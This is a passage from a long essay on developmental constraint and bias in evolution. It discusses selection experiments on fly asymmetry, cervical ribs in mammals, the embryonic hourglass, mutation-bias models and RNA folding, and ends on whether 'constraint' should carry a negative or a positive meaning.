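Coiled shells show how a prediction might work. Each turn of the shell is W times as large as the one before, so the outer edge of the previous turn lies at 1/W of the present outer radius. The inner edge of the present turn lies at D times the present outer radius. Neighbouring turns therefore touch if D is no greater than 1/W, which is 0.5 when W = 2. An engineer would expect touching turns to brace one another and make a stronger shell, and most ammonites did have touching turns. This is only weak evidence for selection,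 because an animal that builds each new turn against the last would produce such shells whether or not they were stronger. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, since the biologist may have overlooked something that matters to the animal.

Measuring selection directly means following individuals. A biologist could test in the laboratory whether longer jaws let a snake swallow larger prey, then find out in the field whether snakes that swallow larger prey leave more young. But weak selection is hard to detect. If 50 per cent of ordinary animals survive and 49 per cent of a variant do, a biologist would have to follow about 39,000 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Yet if the variant always bred true and began as half the population, the same difference would reduce it to less than 1 per cent within 250 generations.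 Selection may also have changed since the form disappeared, and the method requires living variants.

Breeding experiments can show whether usable variants exist. A breeder chooses parents that differ from the population's average by an amount S, then measures R, the amount by which their offspring differ from that same average. The ratio R/S estimates heritability. If the parents average two extra bristles and their offspring average one, the ratio is 0.5. If the offspring return to the old average, the ratio is zero and selection will not change the trait.

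Most traits respond to such breeding. In fruit flies, researchers have shifted arbitrary measures of wing shape by as much as 20 standard deviations. Consistent differences between left and right are an exception. According to *Directional asymmetry* (2017), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that reviews such attempts, Maynard Smith and Sondhi selected fruit flies in 1960 for a consistent left–right difference in the bristles on top of the head, and found no significant increase. In 1965 Beardmore selected one line of flies for more bristles on the right side of the body and another for more on the left. After 50 generations the lines differed only very slightly. Carter and colleagues (2009) found only five earlier experiments of this kind. They then selected for asymmetry in the position of a wing vein for 15 generations, again without a significant response.

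*Lack of Response to Family Selection for Directional Asymmetry in Drosophila melanogaster* (1990) reports another failure to select for left–right asymmetry and offers a developmental explanation. Cells in an embryo respond to gradients that indicate their position, but there was no evidence of a separate gradient running from left to right. If there is none, a mutation could change the bristles at a certain distance from the midline, but would change them on both sides. This explanation greatly strengthens the case for a generative constraint, because it explains why selection for asymmetry failed in animals that vary so readily in other ways. However, the limit may not be absolute, since Carter and colleagues cite very small but consistent asymmetries in the wings of flies from three families, which suggest that some left–right information is available.

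A lack of heritable variation can have other causes. Past selection may have removed the variation, the breeding stock may have been too small to include rare variants, or the unusual flies may have died as embryos.

Comparisons between species can also be interpreted in more than one way. Menser mentions ostracodes, small crustaceans off the Atlantic coast of the United States, whose form changed as little while ice ages came and went in quick succession as it did while the climate was steady. The ostracodes did change during longer-lasting shifts in climate and ocean circulation, as Central America rose between the Atlantic and the Pacific, so variants must have been available at least then. Their stability through the ice ages looks like constraint, but selection that kept reversing direction could have cancelled itself out. Internal selection can also make form follow ancestry, since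 it acts in every habitat.

### Alberch's experiment without selection

These four methods mostly study populations as they are. Alberch's 1982 thought experiment is a more drastic test, in which a population breeds without selection. It starts with one cluster of fruit flies in a morphospace, where the other clusters are separate species or recognizable kinds of mutant, such as wingless flies. As Amundson describes it, the experimenter also raises the mutation rate with chemicals or radiation and records every lethal malformation to track selection among embryos.

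The descendants should fill the gaps between clusters if selection had kept those gaps empty, but form clusters again if development had kept them empty. Most of the clusters would resemble the original ones, but Alberch also expected a few small new ones, made up of forms that selection removes in nature. The new clusters would reveal selective constraints, and the remaining gaps would reveal generative ones. Researchers can come closer to running this experiment with neural networks, because they can draw the parameters at random instead of training them.

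In animals, a gap in the range of forms might remain only because the necessary mutations have not yet occurred together. Embryos also continue to die even when the experimenter protects the adults from selection. Recording malformed embryos helps only if they live long enough to be found.

Alberch later treated malformed animals as a natural version of the experiment. He assumed that such animals die without offspring, so selection could not have built up regular patterns in their malformations over many generations. Yet the malformations do follow regular patterns. Besides the contrast between two-headed and three-headed vertebrates, mammals with a single central eye are fairly common malformations, whereas three-eyed ones are not. Alberch also noted that different mutations can make a chicken wingless, and that environmental disturbances can mimic the effects of many mutations. If unrelated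 causes keep producing the same few results, the most likely reason is that development can respond in only a few ways.

Three-headed embryos may be missing because they almost never form, which is a simpler explanation than the unseen early deaths that Cao and colleagues suspect. If one embryo in 100,000 develops a second head, and a third head requires another, independent accident of the same kind, only one embryo in 10 billion would have three heads. Nobody would expect to find it even if it could live as long as a two-headed one. This rarity would still be a bias in production under the 1985 definition, but it would not show that vertebrate development cannot make three heads.

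Cao and colleagues add that a malformed embryo inherits a developmental system that past selection helped shape. Malformations therefore cannot show what development would be like if selection had never acted on it. They can still be evidence of a constraint in the 1985 sense, however the constraint arose.

### Seven neck vertebrae

Almost all mammals, including giraffes and mice, have seven neck vertebrae; the exceptions are manatees and sloths. The number varies considerably in other four-limbed vertebrates, and mammals vary in the vertebrae farther down the back. Since mammals live in such different ways, a comparison of species would suggest that their development cannot easily produce another number.

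Galis and colleagues looked for the missing variants among deceased human fetuses and infants. The most common variant is a cervical rib, a rib on the seventh neck vertebra. It means that this vertebra has developed partly or wholly as a chest vertebra, leaving six normal ones in the neck. *Evo-Devo of the Human Vertebral Column* (2012), their study of more than 1,000 fetuses and infants, found cervical ribs in 67.42 per cent of them. In about half of these cases, the boundary between the chest and the lower back had also shifted. That boundary forms later, so the group inferred that something had disturbed development for a long time.

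Development therefore produces the variant often, so an inability of embryos to make any other number cannot explain why adults have seven neck vertebrae. According to *Extraordinary incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene mammoths* (2014), about 90 per cent of people with a cervical rib die before they are old enough to reproduce. Galis and colleagues had earlier estimated that 78 per cent die before birth. The high incidence of cervical ribs in mammoths suggests that the embryos of some other mammals also make this change readily.

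These mortality estimates are less certain than the fact that the variant occurs. To work out what share of fetuses with a cervical rib die, researchers need to know how many survivors had one, as well as how many of the dead did. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 fetuses die before their first birthday and 1,000 of these have a cervical rib. If 85 of the 8,500 survivors ever had one, then 1,000 of the 1,085 with the rib died, or 92 per cent. If 3,000 survivors had one before birth and later lost it, then 1,000 of 4,000 died, or 25 per cent.

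The second possibility is realistic. *Anatomical predisposition and neurological vulnerability to brachial plexus birth injury* (2026), a medical review, describes ultrasound scans of fetuses in 1,138 women at an average of 20.6 weeks of pregnancy. In 65 per cent of the fetuses, the researchers saw structures that they took for rudimentary cervical ribs. If 78 per cent of these fetuses had died before birth, about half of the pregnancies would have ended in a death, far more than is normal at that stage. Either many of the structures were not the kind of rib that Galis's group counted, or they usually do no harm and disappear. According to the review, they may fuse with the vertebra as the child grows.

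Other samples give mixed support to the mortality estimates. *The Epidemiological, Morphological, and Clinical Aspects of the Cervical Ribs in Humans* cites a study that found cervical ribs in 43.1 per cent of stillborn fetuses but only 11.8 per cent of liveborn infants who died within a year. This fits the view that fetuses with the rib tend to die earlier, but the infants were also older, so some of them may have lost the rib as they developed. Another survey found cervical ribs in 37.7 per cent of 199 electively aborted fetuses, which had not died of natural causes. Cervical ribs may therefore be rare in adults partly because later development corrects the variant, and not only because fetuses and infants with it die.

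The rib itself is fairly harmless. *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene woolly rhinoceroses* (2017) attributes the deaths to other, serious abnormalities that result from the same disturbance of the early embryo, whether genetic or environmental. Selection against the rib is thus indirect. A narrower generative constraint is still possible. If a mutation changed only the number of neck vertebrae, selection against it would be weak, so its rarity would suggest that development seldom changes the number without causing other damage. Healthy embryos with six neck vertebrae would then be hard to produce, even though unhealthy ones are common.

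### Why embryos look alike in mid-development

Vertebrate embryos differ considerably at first, grow more alike, and then diverge again, a pattern biologists call the developmental hourglass. *The vertebrate phylotypic stage and an early bilaterian-related stage in mouse embryogenesis* (2007) recounts a long disagreement about when the embryos are most alike. Wolpert, who wrote the 1985 paper with eight others, chose the stage when the somites begin to form, while others chose the pharyngula, when the embryo has pouches along its throat. Resemblance is hard to judge by eye because organs appear at different times in different species, so researchers now often compare gene activity. *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* (2026) describes the period of greatest resemblance as a span of development, usually including the pharyngula, rather than a single stage.

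The middle of development could be conserved because embryos that vary at that stage tend to die, which would be a selective constraint, or because development produces little variation then, which would be a generative constraint. It may also only look conserved because species have adapted more at earlier and later stages.

Naoki Irie's group in Tokyo tested the first explanation, under which embryos should be especially likely to die when disturbed in mid-development. In *Embryonic lethality is not sufficient to explain hourglass-like conservation of vertebrate embryos*, Uchida, Uesaka and colleagues (2018) exposed early-, middle- and late-stage embryos of zebrafish, clawed frogs and chickens to heat or to chemicals that block important signals. In all three species, the early embryos were the most likely to die. They also used ultraviolet light to cause mutations in zebrafish and frogs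 and tracked survival, which fell most steeply around gastrulation, when the embryo's cells rearrange themselves into layers, well before the pharyngula.

This is strong evidence against embryonic death as the main cause of the hourglass, at least in these species. It does not exclude selection altogether, because an embryo damaged in mid-development might hatch and later fail to breed, and a count of dead embryos would miss it. None of the three species is a mammal, so the experiment does not directly contradict what Galis's group found in humans.

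The group then looked for a generative constraint. *Potential contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation* (2022) describes an experiment with inbred medaka, a small Japanese fish. The embryos were almost identical genetically and grew in the same conditions, so any differences between them had to come mostly from chance events during development. The researchers measured gene activity across the whole embryo at successive stages and found that embryos differed least in mid-development. They then compared two wild populations of medaka, which had accumulated different mutations in different surroundings, and found that the middle stages again differed less than the others.

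The inbred fish provide the clearer evidence, because selection between genotypes cannot explain differences among animals with the same genotype. But they show how development responds to accidents, and its response to mutations might be different. The wild fish carry different mutations, but selection has had a chance to remove some of them. Past selection may also have made the middle stages stable. If so, the constraint would still be generative in the present, even though selection produced it.

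A nematode experiment by Zalts and colleagues, which the medaka study discusses, comes closer to Alberch's proposal. They let worms evolve with almost no positive selection, the kind that spreads advantageous variants. Gene activity still varied least in mid-development, so the hourglass can arise without adaptation, and greater adaptation at other stages cannot be the whole explanation. But the design does not preserve mutants that die or fail to reproduce, so the experiment alone cannot show whether few mid-development variants arose or harmful ones were lost.

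### Embryos in a dish

An ideal test would follow every embryo from the start, which is nearly impossible in a mammal's womb. This is easier with embryo models grown from stem cells, because researchers can grow dozens to thousands at once, watch each clump of cells organize itself, and change its genes, chemical signals or physical surroundings. Cao and colleagues point out that this lets researchers see at which stage unusual forms fail.

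The models can also show what cells can do without the rest of the embryo. In one type, the gastruloid, a ball of mouse stem cells lengthens and develops a front and a rear. This happens under many laboratory procedures and without the tissues that surround a natural embryo, so the cells themselves must supply much of the order. Gastruloids form reliably from about 100 to 1,000 cells, but outside that range their parts lose the right proportions.

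Cells can make some forms that they do not normally produce. Ordinary gastruloids do not build a neat row of somites beside a neural tube, but both structures form together when researchers add, at the right moment, a gel resembling the material around cells in the body. Someone who had seen only untreated gastruloids might have concluded that the cells could not make these structures.

The models also become less reliable as they become more complete. Simple ones succeed in 70 to 95 per cent of attempts, but models of an entire early embryo with its supporting tissues usually succeed in only 0.1 to 2 per cent. Cao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect internal selection, because more can go wrong in a longer and more complex course of development. For example, if each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a sequence of 20 steps succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time. But the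 low rates may also reflect unsuitable culture conditions, and a biologist could learn little from those about why embryos fail in nature.

Models grown from stem cells cannot provide Alberch's selection-free population. The cells come from animals with a long history of selection, and the models cannot reproduce, so nothing evolves. Some models also skip stages that natural embryos pass through. If a model produces an unusual form, its cells can make that form under those conditions, but a natural embryo might have no mutation that would lead to it. If a model fails to produce the form, it might still do so with a different gel or signal.

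### What would decide a case

To show that a constraint is selective, a biologist has to find the variant early and account for what happens to it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 embryos have an unusual form on the second day and only one hatches with it, while nearly all the ordinary embryos hatch. If the biologist finds the other 99 dead, selection explains most of the form's rarity. Identifying the cause of death strengthens this case, especially if repairing the defect responsible lets the unusual embryos live. If the 99 instead hatched looking normal, later development has corrected them, as it may correct many cervical ribs.

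To support a generative constraint, a search has to cover many embryos as well as early ones. If a biologist finds no example of a form among n embryos, the form could still arise at a rate of up to about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Finding none in 30,000 embryos therefore shows only that the form arises in fewer than about 1 in 10,000. Finding none is stronger evidence of a constraint if the same embryos vary freely in other respects, because this shows that there were enough mutations to reveal a form that development could produce.

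Even then, the best evidence would come from changing the developmental process that supposedly causes the gap. If fruit flies lack asymmetrical bristles because their embryos have no suitable left–right signal, supplying one should make asymmetrical flies appear, and selection for asymmetry should begin to work. If asymmetrical embryos appeared but all died, there would also be a selective constraint, which the generative one had hidden.

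## The difference between a bias and an absolute limit

After 50 generations of selection for asymmetry, Beardmore's fruit flies were still almost symmetrical. Suitable variants may arise very rarely, or fly embryos may be unable to produce them. Both are developmental constraints under the 1985 definition. Some later authors use "constraint" only when such variants are completely absent, though *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* describes the difference between rarity and absence as a matter of degree.

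Suppose each newborn has a probability p of being a new variant, B. If p is above zero but lower than the probability of some other variant, development is biased against B. If p is zero, B can never appear, and the limit is absolute. In a population with 1,000 births per generation, the first B will take an average of 10 generations to appear if p is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 generations if p is 1 in a million. The constraint on palm trunks can be at most a bias, because a few palms do branch. People who train neural networks likewise distinguish soft restrictions, which discourage a solution, from hard ones, which exclude it.

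### Which of two useful variants takes over

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, used a simple model to find out when differences in how likely variants are to arise affect the outcome of evolution. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky (2009), in *Climbing Mount Probable*, set out its assumptions. Each organism has one copy of each gene, and all start with the same genotype. A mutation in one gene produces variant A, and a mutation in another produces variant B. Both are fitter than the starting genotype, and neither is present at the start. Each is a separate fitness peak, so the population ends up with one or the other.

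Suppose A arises once in 100,000 births and has an advantage of 0.01, meaning that its carriers leave 1 per cent more young than the starting type. B arises once in a million births and has an advantage of 0.02. With 1,000 births per generation, a new A appears every 100 generations on average. Most new mutants, even useful ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. The probability that one takes over is about twice its advantage, or 2 per cent for A, so a successful A arises about once in 5,000 generations. A new B appears every 1,000 generations and has a 4 per cent chance, so a successful B arises about once in 25,000 generations. The odds that A takes over rather than B are:

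(rate of A × advantage of A) / (rate of B × advantage of B) = (10 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.02) = 5

A therefore takes over in about five populations out of six, although B is fitter. In this formula, a tenfold difference in production changes the odds as much as a tenfold difference in advantage.

Simulations with these advantages gave results close to the formula in populations of 1,000. In populations of 10, chance outweighed such small advantages, and the odds were close to the ratio of the two production rates. In much larger populations the formula became less accurate, but the bias still affected the outcome. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) also reports that raising both advantages together, up to 200-fold, did not change the odds, so the effect of the bias does not depend on weak selection.

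The calculation is the same whatever causes the bias. A may arise more often than B because one kind of DNA change is more common than another, or because more mutations lead to A, as in the genetic code. If four equally common mutations lead to A and one leads to B, the odds shift in A's favour by a factor of four.

The bias in production has essentially no effect if both variants are present from the start. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky repeated the simulation with populations of 10,000 in which 0.5 or 1 per cent of individuals already carried each variant, and the fitter variant nearly always won. Once both variants have escaped early loss, they compete directly. The carriers of B multiply slightly faster than the carriers of A, and over 1,000 generations this difference increases the ratio of B to A about 19,000-fold, which is far more than enough to overcome a tenfold head start for A.

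If development never produces B, B's rate in the formula is zero, and no advantage can make up for that. The table compares the three situations, assuming that A is available.

| | New variants are rare | Every variant that development can produce is already present |
|---|---|---|
| A arises ten times as often as B | A wins about five times in six | B wins almost every time |
| B never arises | A wins | A wins |

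Plentiful variation weakens a bias but not an absolute limit. Stoltzfus uses two kinds of restaurant to contrast variants that are all available at once with variants that arrive one at a time. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes the cherry pie, and would settle for apple only if there were no cherry. At a sushi bar where a conveyor belt brings the dishes past one by one, with five salmon for every tuna, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon.

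Most populations are probably somewhere between these extremes. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes simulations of protein evolution that measured the influence of mutation bias on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (fully proportional). It was close to 1 when the population produced about one relevant mutation every 10,000 generations. It fell towards 0 mostly as the supply rose from one such mutation every 100 generations to one every generation.

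The model covers only one step of evolution. In longer simulations of protein evolution, Stoltzfus found that when every uphill path led to a single best protein, a bias affected the path a population took but not where it ended up. When there were many local peaks, populations tended to stop at one that the bias favoured. An absolute limit can prevent a population from ever reaching the best form, even if it is the only peak.

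### The argument that mutation is too weak

Around 1930, Fisher and Haldane concluded that mutation could not direct evolution. They considered a harmful variant that mutation keeps producing and selection keeps removing. Its frequency settles at roughly the mutation rate divided by its selective disadvantage. If the variant arises once in 100,000 births and has a disadvantage of 0.01, its frequency will stay at about 0.1 per cent. Mutation rates are usually much lower than the disadvantages that selection acts on, so a harmful variant stays rare even if mutation favours it. Fisher wrote that theories in which mutation directs evolution "must be set aside", and leading architects of the Synthesis repeated the argument.

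Maynard Smith and colleagues questioned this view in 1985 but did not explain how a bias in production could affect evolution while selection was acting. Reeve and Sherman later criticized them for offering no mechanism. Stoltzfus thinks Maynard Smith and colleagues would surely have used the result of the two-variant model if they had known it.

Yampolsky and Stoltzfus objected that the older argument treats mutation only as a pressure on the frequencies of existing variants. In their model, mutation also introduces new variants, and a bias in mutation affects which useful one succeeds first. Fisher and Haldane's calculation still holds, in that a harmful variant would not normally take over even if mutation produced it ten times as often. But it does not follow that mutation bias cannot influence the direction of evolution, because a population may have several ways to improve and take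 the one that mutation produces most often.

An experiment with bacteria supports this. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes 284 cultures that adapted to the antibiotic rifampicin. Among the resistance mutations whose rates the researchers measured, the most common arose 30 times as often as the rarest, but their chances of taking over once they had arisen should have differed less than twofold. As the model predicts, mutations that arose more often also took over more often, and the two that did so most often had only mid-range fitness.

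Researchers still disagree about how widely the model applies. One objection is that production biases matter only under narrow conditions, such as small populations, weak selection or high mutation rates. *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, by Cano, Couce and colleagues, answers that the model requires none of these. But it does not list a shortage of existing variation among the unnecessary conditions, and the simulations that began with both variants show that such a shortage matters a great deal. Most traits respond readily to selective breeding, and in those a modest bias in new mutations may make little difference, while a limit would still matter. Variation in a trait does not guarantee that every useful form is available, though. Cano and colleagues consider the practical importance of these biases well established for molecules but largely unexplored at higher levels, which would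 include the shapes of animals.

### When a bias is as good as a limit

If variants arise one at a time, a greater advantage can compensate for only a limited amount of bias. A new copy of variant A with an advantage of 0.01 has a 2 per cent chance of taking over. B's chance cannot exceed 100 per cent, which is 50 times as high, however great its advantage is. If B arises a million times less often than A, the odds against B are at least 20,000 to 1.

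Biases can be far larger than that in RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit. Some RNA carries instructions for making proteins, while noncoding RNA has other functions in the cell. An RNA chain folds as its units pair up, and this pairing largely determines its shape and affects what it can do. The sequence of units is the genotype, the folded shape is the phenotype, and folding is a very simple stand-in for development. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) compares the RNA shapes found in nature with those that random sequences produce.

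They generated random sequences of six lengths, from 40 to 126 units, with every sequence of a given length equally likely. They sampled 5 million sequences for each of the two shortest lengths and 1 million for each of the others, without using any measure of fitness. A computer program predicted how each sequence would fold, and the team grouped the results into broad shapes, ignoring small differences in pairing. They then did the same with natural noncoding sequences from a public database.

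| Length in units | Possible shapes (approximate) | Shapes found in the database | Of these, also found by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 thousand | 18 | 18 |
| 55 | 10 million | 63 | 63 |
| 70 | 1 million | 16 | 16 |
| 85 | 100 million | 25 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 billion | 35 | 35 |
| 126 | 1 trillion | 68 | 68 |

The number of possible shapes drops between lengths of 55 and 70 units because the team grouped shapes more broadly for the longer molecules. At 126 units, the database contains about one in 15 billion of the possible shapes. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁵ sequences of that length, yet a million random ones produced all 68 natural shapes.

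Random sampling also predicted how common the natural shapes are. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between their frequencies in the random sample and in the database was between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. One exception, the shape that includes the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, was more common in the database than predicted, perhaps because researchers have studied it so much.

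Dingle and colleagues attribute these patterns to phenotype bias, meaning that some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. For detailed structures 100 units long, they cite an estimate that the most common has more than 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest. *The Arrival of the Frequent* found that the time a population takes to discover a shape is roughly inversely proportional to the shape's frequency among all sequences. If a shape had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of arising in each new mutant, and a trillion mutants arose every day, the average wait would be about 200,000 times the age of the universe. Every shape has a chance above zero, but most are so rare that evolution is very unlikely to find them. Dingle and colleagues call this a "findability constraint".

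This bias limits which shapes selection has to work with, but selection still matters. Dingle and colleagues suggest that once evolution finds a shape that is good enough, selection mostly refines the sequence and keeps the shape. Selection might also favour common shapes, for example because they tend to survive mutations better, as more of the neighbouring sequences fold in the same way. But selection alone would be very unlikely to reproduce the frequencies of random sampling so closely.

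The share of possible shapes that occur in nature is less certain than the match in frequencies. The database had only 8,619 different natural sequences of 55 units, so a shape that occurs in one natural molecule in a million would probably be missing from it. Many of the sequences may also share ancestors, in which case they did not evolve the same shape independently. The program predicted the folding of both natural and random sequences, so its errors could make the two sets look more alike than they are. However, the team found similar patterns in another database, whose structures were determined by comparing related sequences instead of folding them by computer, so such errors are a less likely explanation.

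Besides RNA, phenotype bias also appears in models of protein folding and molecular self-assembly, according to *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*. The same approach can't show whether animal development is biased to a similar degree, because nobody can grow animals from random genomes and count the resulting phenotypes.

Dingle and colleagues contrast RNA with the five-digit limb of land vertebrates. If evolution started again, they expect much the same RNA shapes to appear, because the bias comes from the physics of folding. The number of digits might be different, because it probably depends on a developmental pathway that an early lineage happened to acquire. More time would add some RNA shapes, but each further increase would take many times longer than the last.

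### What could show that a limit is absolute

A single example of a variant, such as a two-headed mammal, disproves an absolute limit against it, but a search that fails to find one can never prove the limit, because a longer search might still succeed.

Researchers can sometimes make hidden variants appear by removing a bias. Horton and colleagues did this with bacteria in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built* (2021). *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* recounts how they used two strains that had lost the ability to move. More than 95 per cent of the time, the first strain adapted through the same single-letter DNA change, at a hotspot where mutations are especially frequent. The second used mutations in various genes. When the researchers removed the hotspot by altering nearby DNA without changing the protein, the first strain began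 to adapt in other ways that had been possible all along. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* warns that the routes a hotspot masks may lead to fitter forms.

Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, changed the mutation bias across the whole genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Normally, about 54 per cent of its single-letter mutations are of a kind called transitions, compared with the 33 per cent expected if all changes were equally likely. The team engineered strains in which transitions made up anywhere from 2 to 97 per cent. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that favoured the normally rare kinds of mutation had access to a wider set of useful mutations. Strains that exaggerated the normal bias had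 up to ten times fewer useful mutations.

Another possible test is to increase the supply of variation. If B is fitter but seldom arises, it should win more often in larger populations or at higher mutation rates, whereas if an absolute limit prevents B from arising, it will still be missing. But a thousandfold increase in supply would do little for a variant whose chance of arising is 1 in 10³⁰, so its continued absence would not show that the chance is zero.

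To show that a variant is impossible, researchers need either a complete list of what can arise or an argument from the rules that produce variants. Researchers have folded every RNA sequence 20 units long, about a trillion sequences. If a shape is missing from the results, no sequence of that length can produce it under the folding rules. In the invented shell example, a list of eight genotypes was enough to exclude a fast-growing, open shell.

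An absolute limit can be proved from the rules, without listing every possible case. In a hairpin, the simplest RNA fold, the chain bends back and two of its units pair. Dingle and colleagues' folding rules require at least three unpaired units at the bend, so a hairpin needs at least five units. None of the 256 possible chains of four units can form one.

Both methods are only as reliable as the rules they start from. Biologists know the rules of folding much better than the rules of embryonic development, and no list of an animal's possible genotypes could be complete. A well-understood mechanism can still provide strong evidence of a limit, as it would if fruit fly embryos proved to have no left–right signal for their bristles. But a mutation might supply such a signal in a later generation, so the limit would hold only while development works as it does now.

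Which variants can arise also depends on the starting genotype. *The Arrival of the Frequent* reports pairs of RNA shapes with no single mutation leading from one to the other, even where the target shape was common among all sequences. A population might still reach the target through intermediate shapes. A claim that a variant is impossible should therefore specify which genotypes the population has and what kinds of mutation can occur.

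The genetic code shows how much this difference can matter. The amino acids methionine and tryptophan have the codes ATG and TGG, so replacing methionine with tryptophan requires changing two letters. If mutations altered only one letter at a time, the chance of making this replacement in a single step would be zero. But Stoltzfus and Yampolsky point out that mutations sometimes change two or three neighbouring letters at once, at a rate only 100 to 1,000 times lower than single-letter changes. The replacement can therefore happen in one step, though rarely.

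## Development as a positive direction, and the question of a baseline

If variant A arises ten times as often as variant B, a biologist can say that development holds B back or that it favours A. The choice of description doesn't change either variant's odds of taking over. The word "constraint" suggests only the first description. Since about 2000 many biologists have preferred "developmental bias", which covers both. In 2021 the evolutionary biologist Isaac Salazar-Ciudad objected that both terms compare development with an imaginary state in which all forms can arise equally easily.

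### How "constraint" came to sound negative

Brigandt traces the negative sense partly to Gould and Lewontin's attack on adaptationism, which made the term "developmental constraint" widely known. Defenders of the standard theory mostly replied that constraints exist but seldom override selection, treating the two as opposing forces. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (2024) reports that before about 2000, biologists typically thought that rules of development influenced evolution only by impeding selection. According to *How are biology concepts used and transformed*, biologists now prefer "developmental bias" and "evolvability", the capacity to evolve, because "constraint" wrongly suggests that development always prevents variation.

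The critics of adaptationism had been less one-sided than this history implies. Brigandt shows that participants in the 1981 Dahlem conference repeatedly paired constraints with opportunities. According to one conference report, whenever someone mentioned a constraint, someone else would call it an evolutionary opportunity. For example, starfish and their relatives have five similar parts arranged around a centre. The participants thought this plan severely limited the bodies these animals could develop but still allowed them to diversify extensively. They also noted that animal cells depend on contact with other cells to divide and move, which restricts each cell but makes tissues possible.

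Nuño de la Rosa and Müller defend the 1985 paper in the same way. In their view, Alberch and the joint definition both described constraints as tendencies that help determine how form changes, rather than mere limitations, and the later dispute over positive and negative constraints was largely rhetorical. But the 1985 paper also urged "extreme caution in claiming that such constraints are responsible for evolutionary trends", so readers had some reason to associate constraints more with limits than with directions.

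McInerney's newsletter essay *Constraints Make Things* is a current version of the positive reading. Animals share an ancient set of developmental genes, and McInerney argues that new body plans came from regulating these genes in new ways, which was possible only because the genes stayed the same. The argument is a good reason not to equate constraint with a lack of diversity. It is weaker evidence for a bias in production, because the genes may stay the same only because embryos with altered copies die.

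### Gould's snails

Gould tried to keep the word "constraint" and widen its meaning. He defined constraints as sources of change, or restrictions on it, that do not come from the causes named in a favoured theory. For Darwinians the favoured cause is natural selection, so anything else that gives evolution a direction counts as a constraint.

His example in 1989 was *Cerion*, a genus of Caribbean land snails. The shell is a stack of turns, or whorls, and growth stops within a limited range of sizes. A snail with larger whorls therefore reaches adult size with fewer of them and has a squatter shell. Suppose that every shell is four times as wide as each whorl is high, and that growth stops when the shell's height and width add up to 36 millimetres. If the whorls are 3 millimetres high, the adult shell has eight of them and is 24 millimetres high and 12 wide. If they are 4 millimetres high,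 it has five and is 20 millimetres high and 16 wide.

If selection favours larger whorls, squat shells will evolve too, even if squatness is useless. The link between large whorls and squatness therefore gives evolution a direction as well as ruling out some combinations. Gould added that a useless by-product may later become useful. The link depends on whatever makes *Cerion* stop growing as well as on geometry, because a lineage whose snails grew to a larger adult size could have larger whorls without having fewer.

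Stone, in *Computer-Simulated Shell Size and Shape Variation*, tested a related proposal, that geometry explains why real *Cerion* shells fall into separate groups. The simulated shells formed a continuous range of sizes and shapes. Shells intermediate between these groups are therefore geometrically possible, and their absence needs another explanation, such as selection or a growth rule missing from the model. This does not refute Gould's link between whorl size and whorl number, which could hold across a continuous range.

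### Arthur's developmental drive

Gould defended the positive sense of "constraint" by pointing out that people used to say "I feel constrained to speak" to mean that they felt compelled to. Arthur and Falkenberg record in the interview *Developmental bias* that Wallace Arthur found this unconvincing, because that usage had disappeared long ago and was unlikely to return. Arthur also thought that a negative name put developmental biologists at a disadvantage in debates with people who could appeal to natural selection, which sounds positive. In 2001 Arthur therefore proposed "developmental drive" for the tendency of development to favour certain variants. "Developmental constraint" would keep its negative meaning, and "developmental bias" would cover both.

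Arthur's favourite example is the centipede. Chipman, Arthur and Akam (2004), in *A double segment periodicity underlies segment generation in centipede development*, report that centipedes have between 15 and 191 segments with legs, one pair per segment, and that the number is always odd. In the largest group, the soil-dwelling geophilomorphs, it ranges from 27 to 191, and no species has any of the 82 even numbers in between.

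Centipedes probably have odd numbers of leg pairs because the embryo first makes double units, each of which becomes two segments. Gene activity shows that the venom claws just behind the head are modified legs. Counting them makes the total even, so a centipede with 191 pairs of walking legs would have 192 such segments, made from 96 double units. Selection against even numbers is also conceivable, but Arthur thinks it makes little sense, and it is hard to see why 48 pairs of legs would serve an animal worse than both 47 and 49. In *The interaction between developmental bias and natural selection*, Arthur calls the centipedes a particularly clear but unusual example of developmental bias.

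Arthur remarks that it makes no difference whether biologists call this a constraint against even numbers or a drive towards odd ones. With only two alternatives, each description implies the other. With more alternatives, one description can be more informative than the other. A botanist learns which leaf-spiral angles to expect from knowing that a plant favours angles near 137.5 degrees, but not from knowing that it seldom produces 120-degree spirals.

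Falkenberg made a similar point about work by the biologist Jukka Jernvall's group, which used molar development in mice to predict the relative size and number of teeth in other rodents. Such a prediction identifies the paths open to evolution, rather than only the closed ones. Arthur agreed that drive was no longer simply the opposite of constraint, and hoped that studying developmental processes in more detail would lead to better terms.

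### When a bias speeds adaptation and when it slows it

A drive towards certain variants helps a population adapt only if those variants are useful. Arthur therefore argues in *Beyond constraints and spandrels* that the direction of evolution depends on how bias and selection interact. In *Developmental bias and evolution*, Uller, Moczek and colleagues (2018) likewise reject the choice between bias and selection as a false dichotomy, and add that selection can shape a bias.

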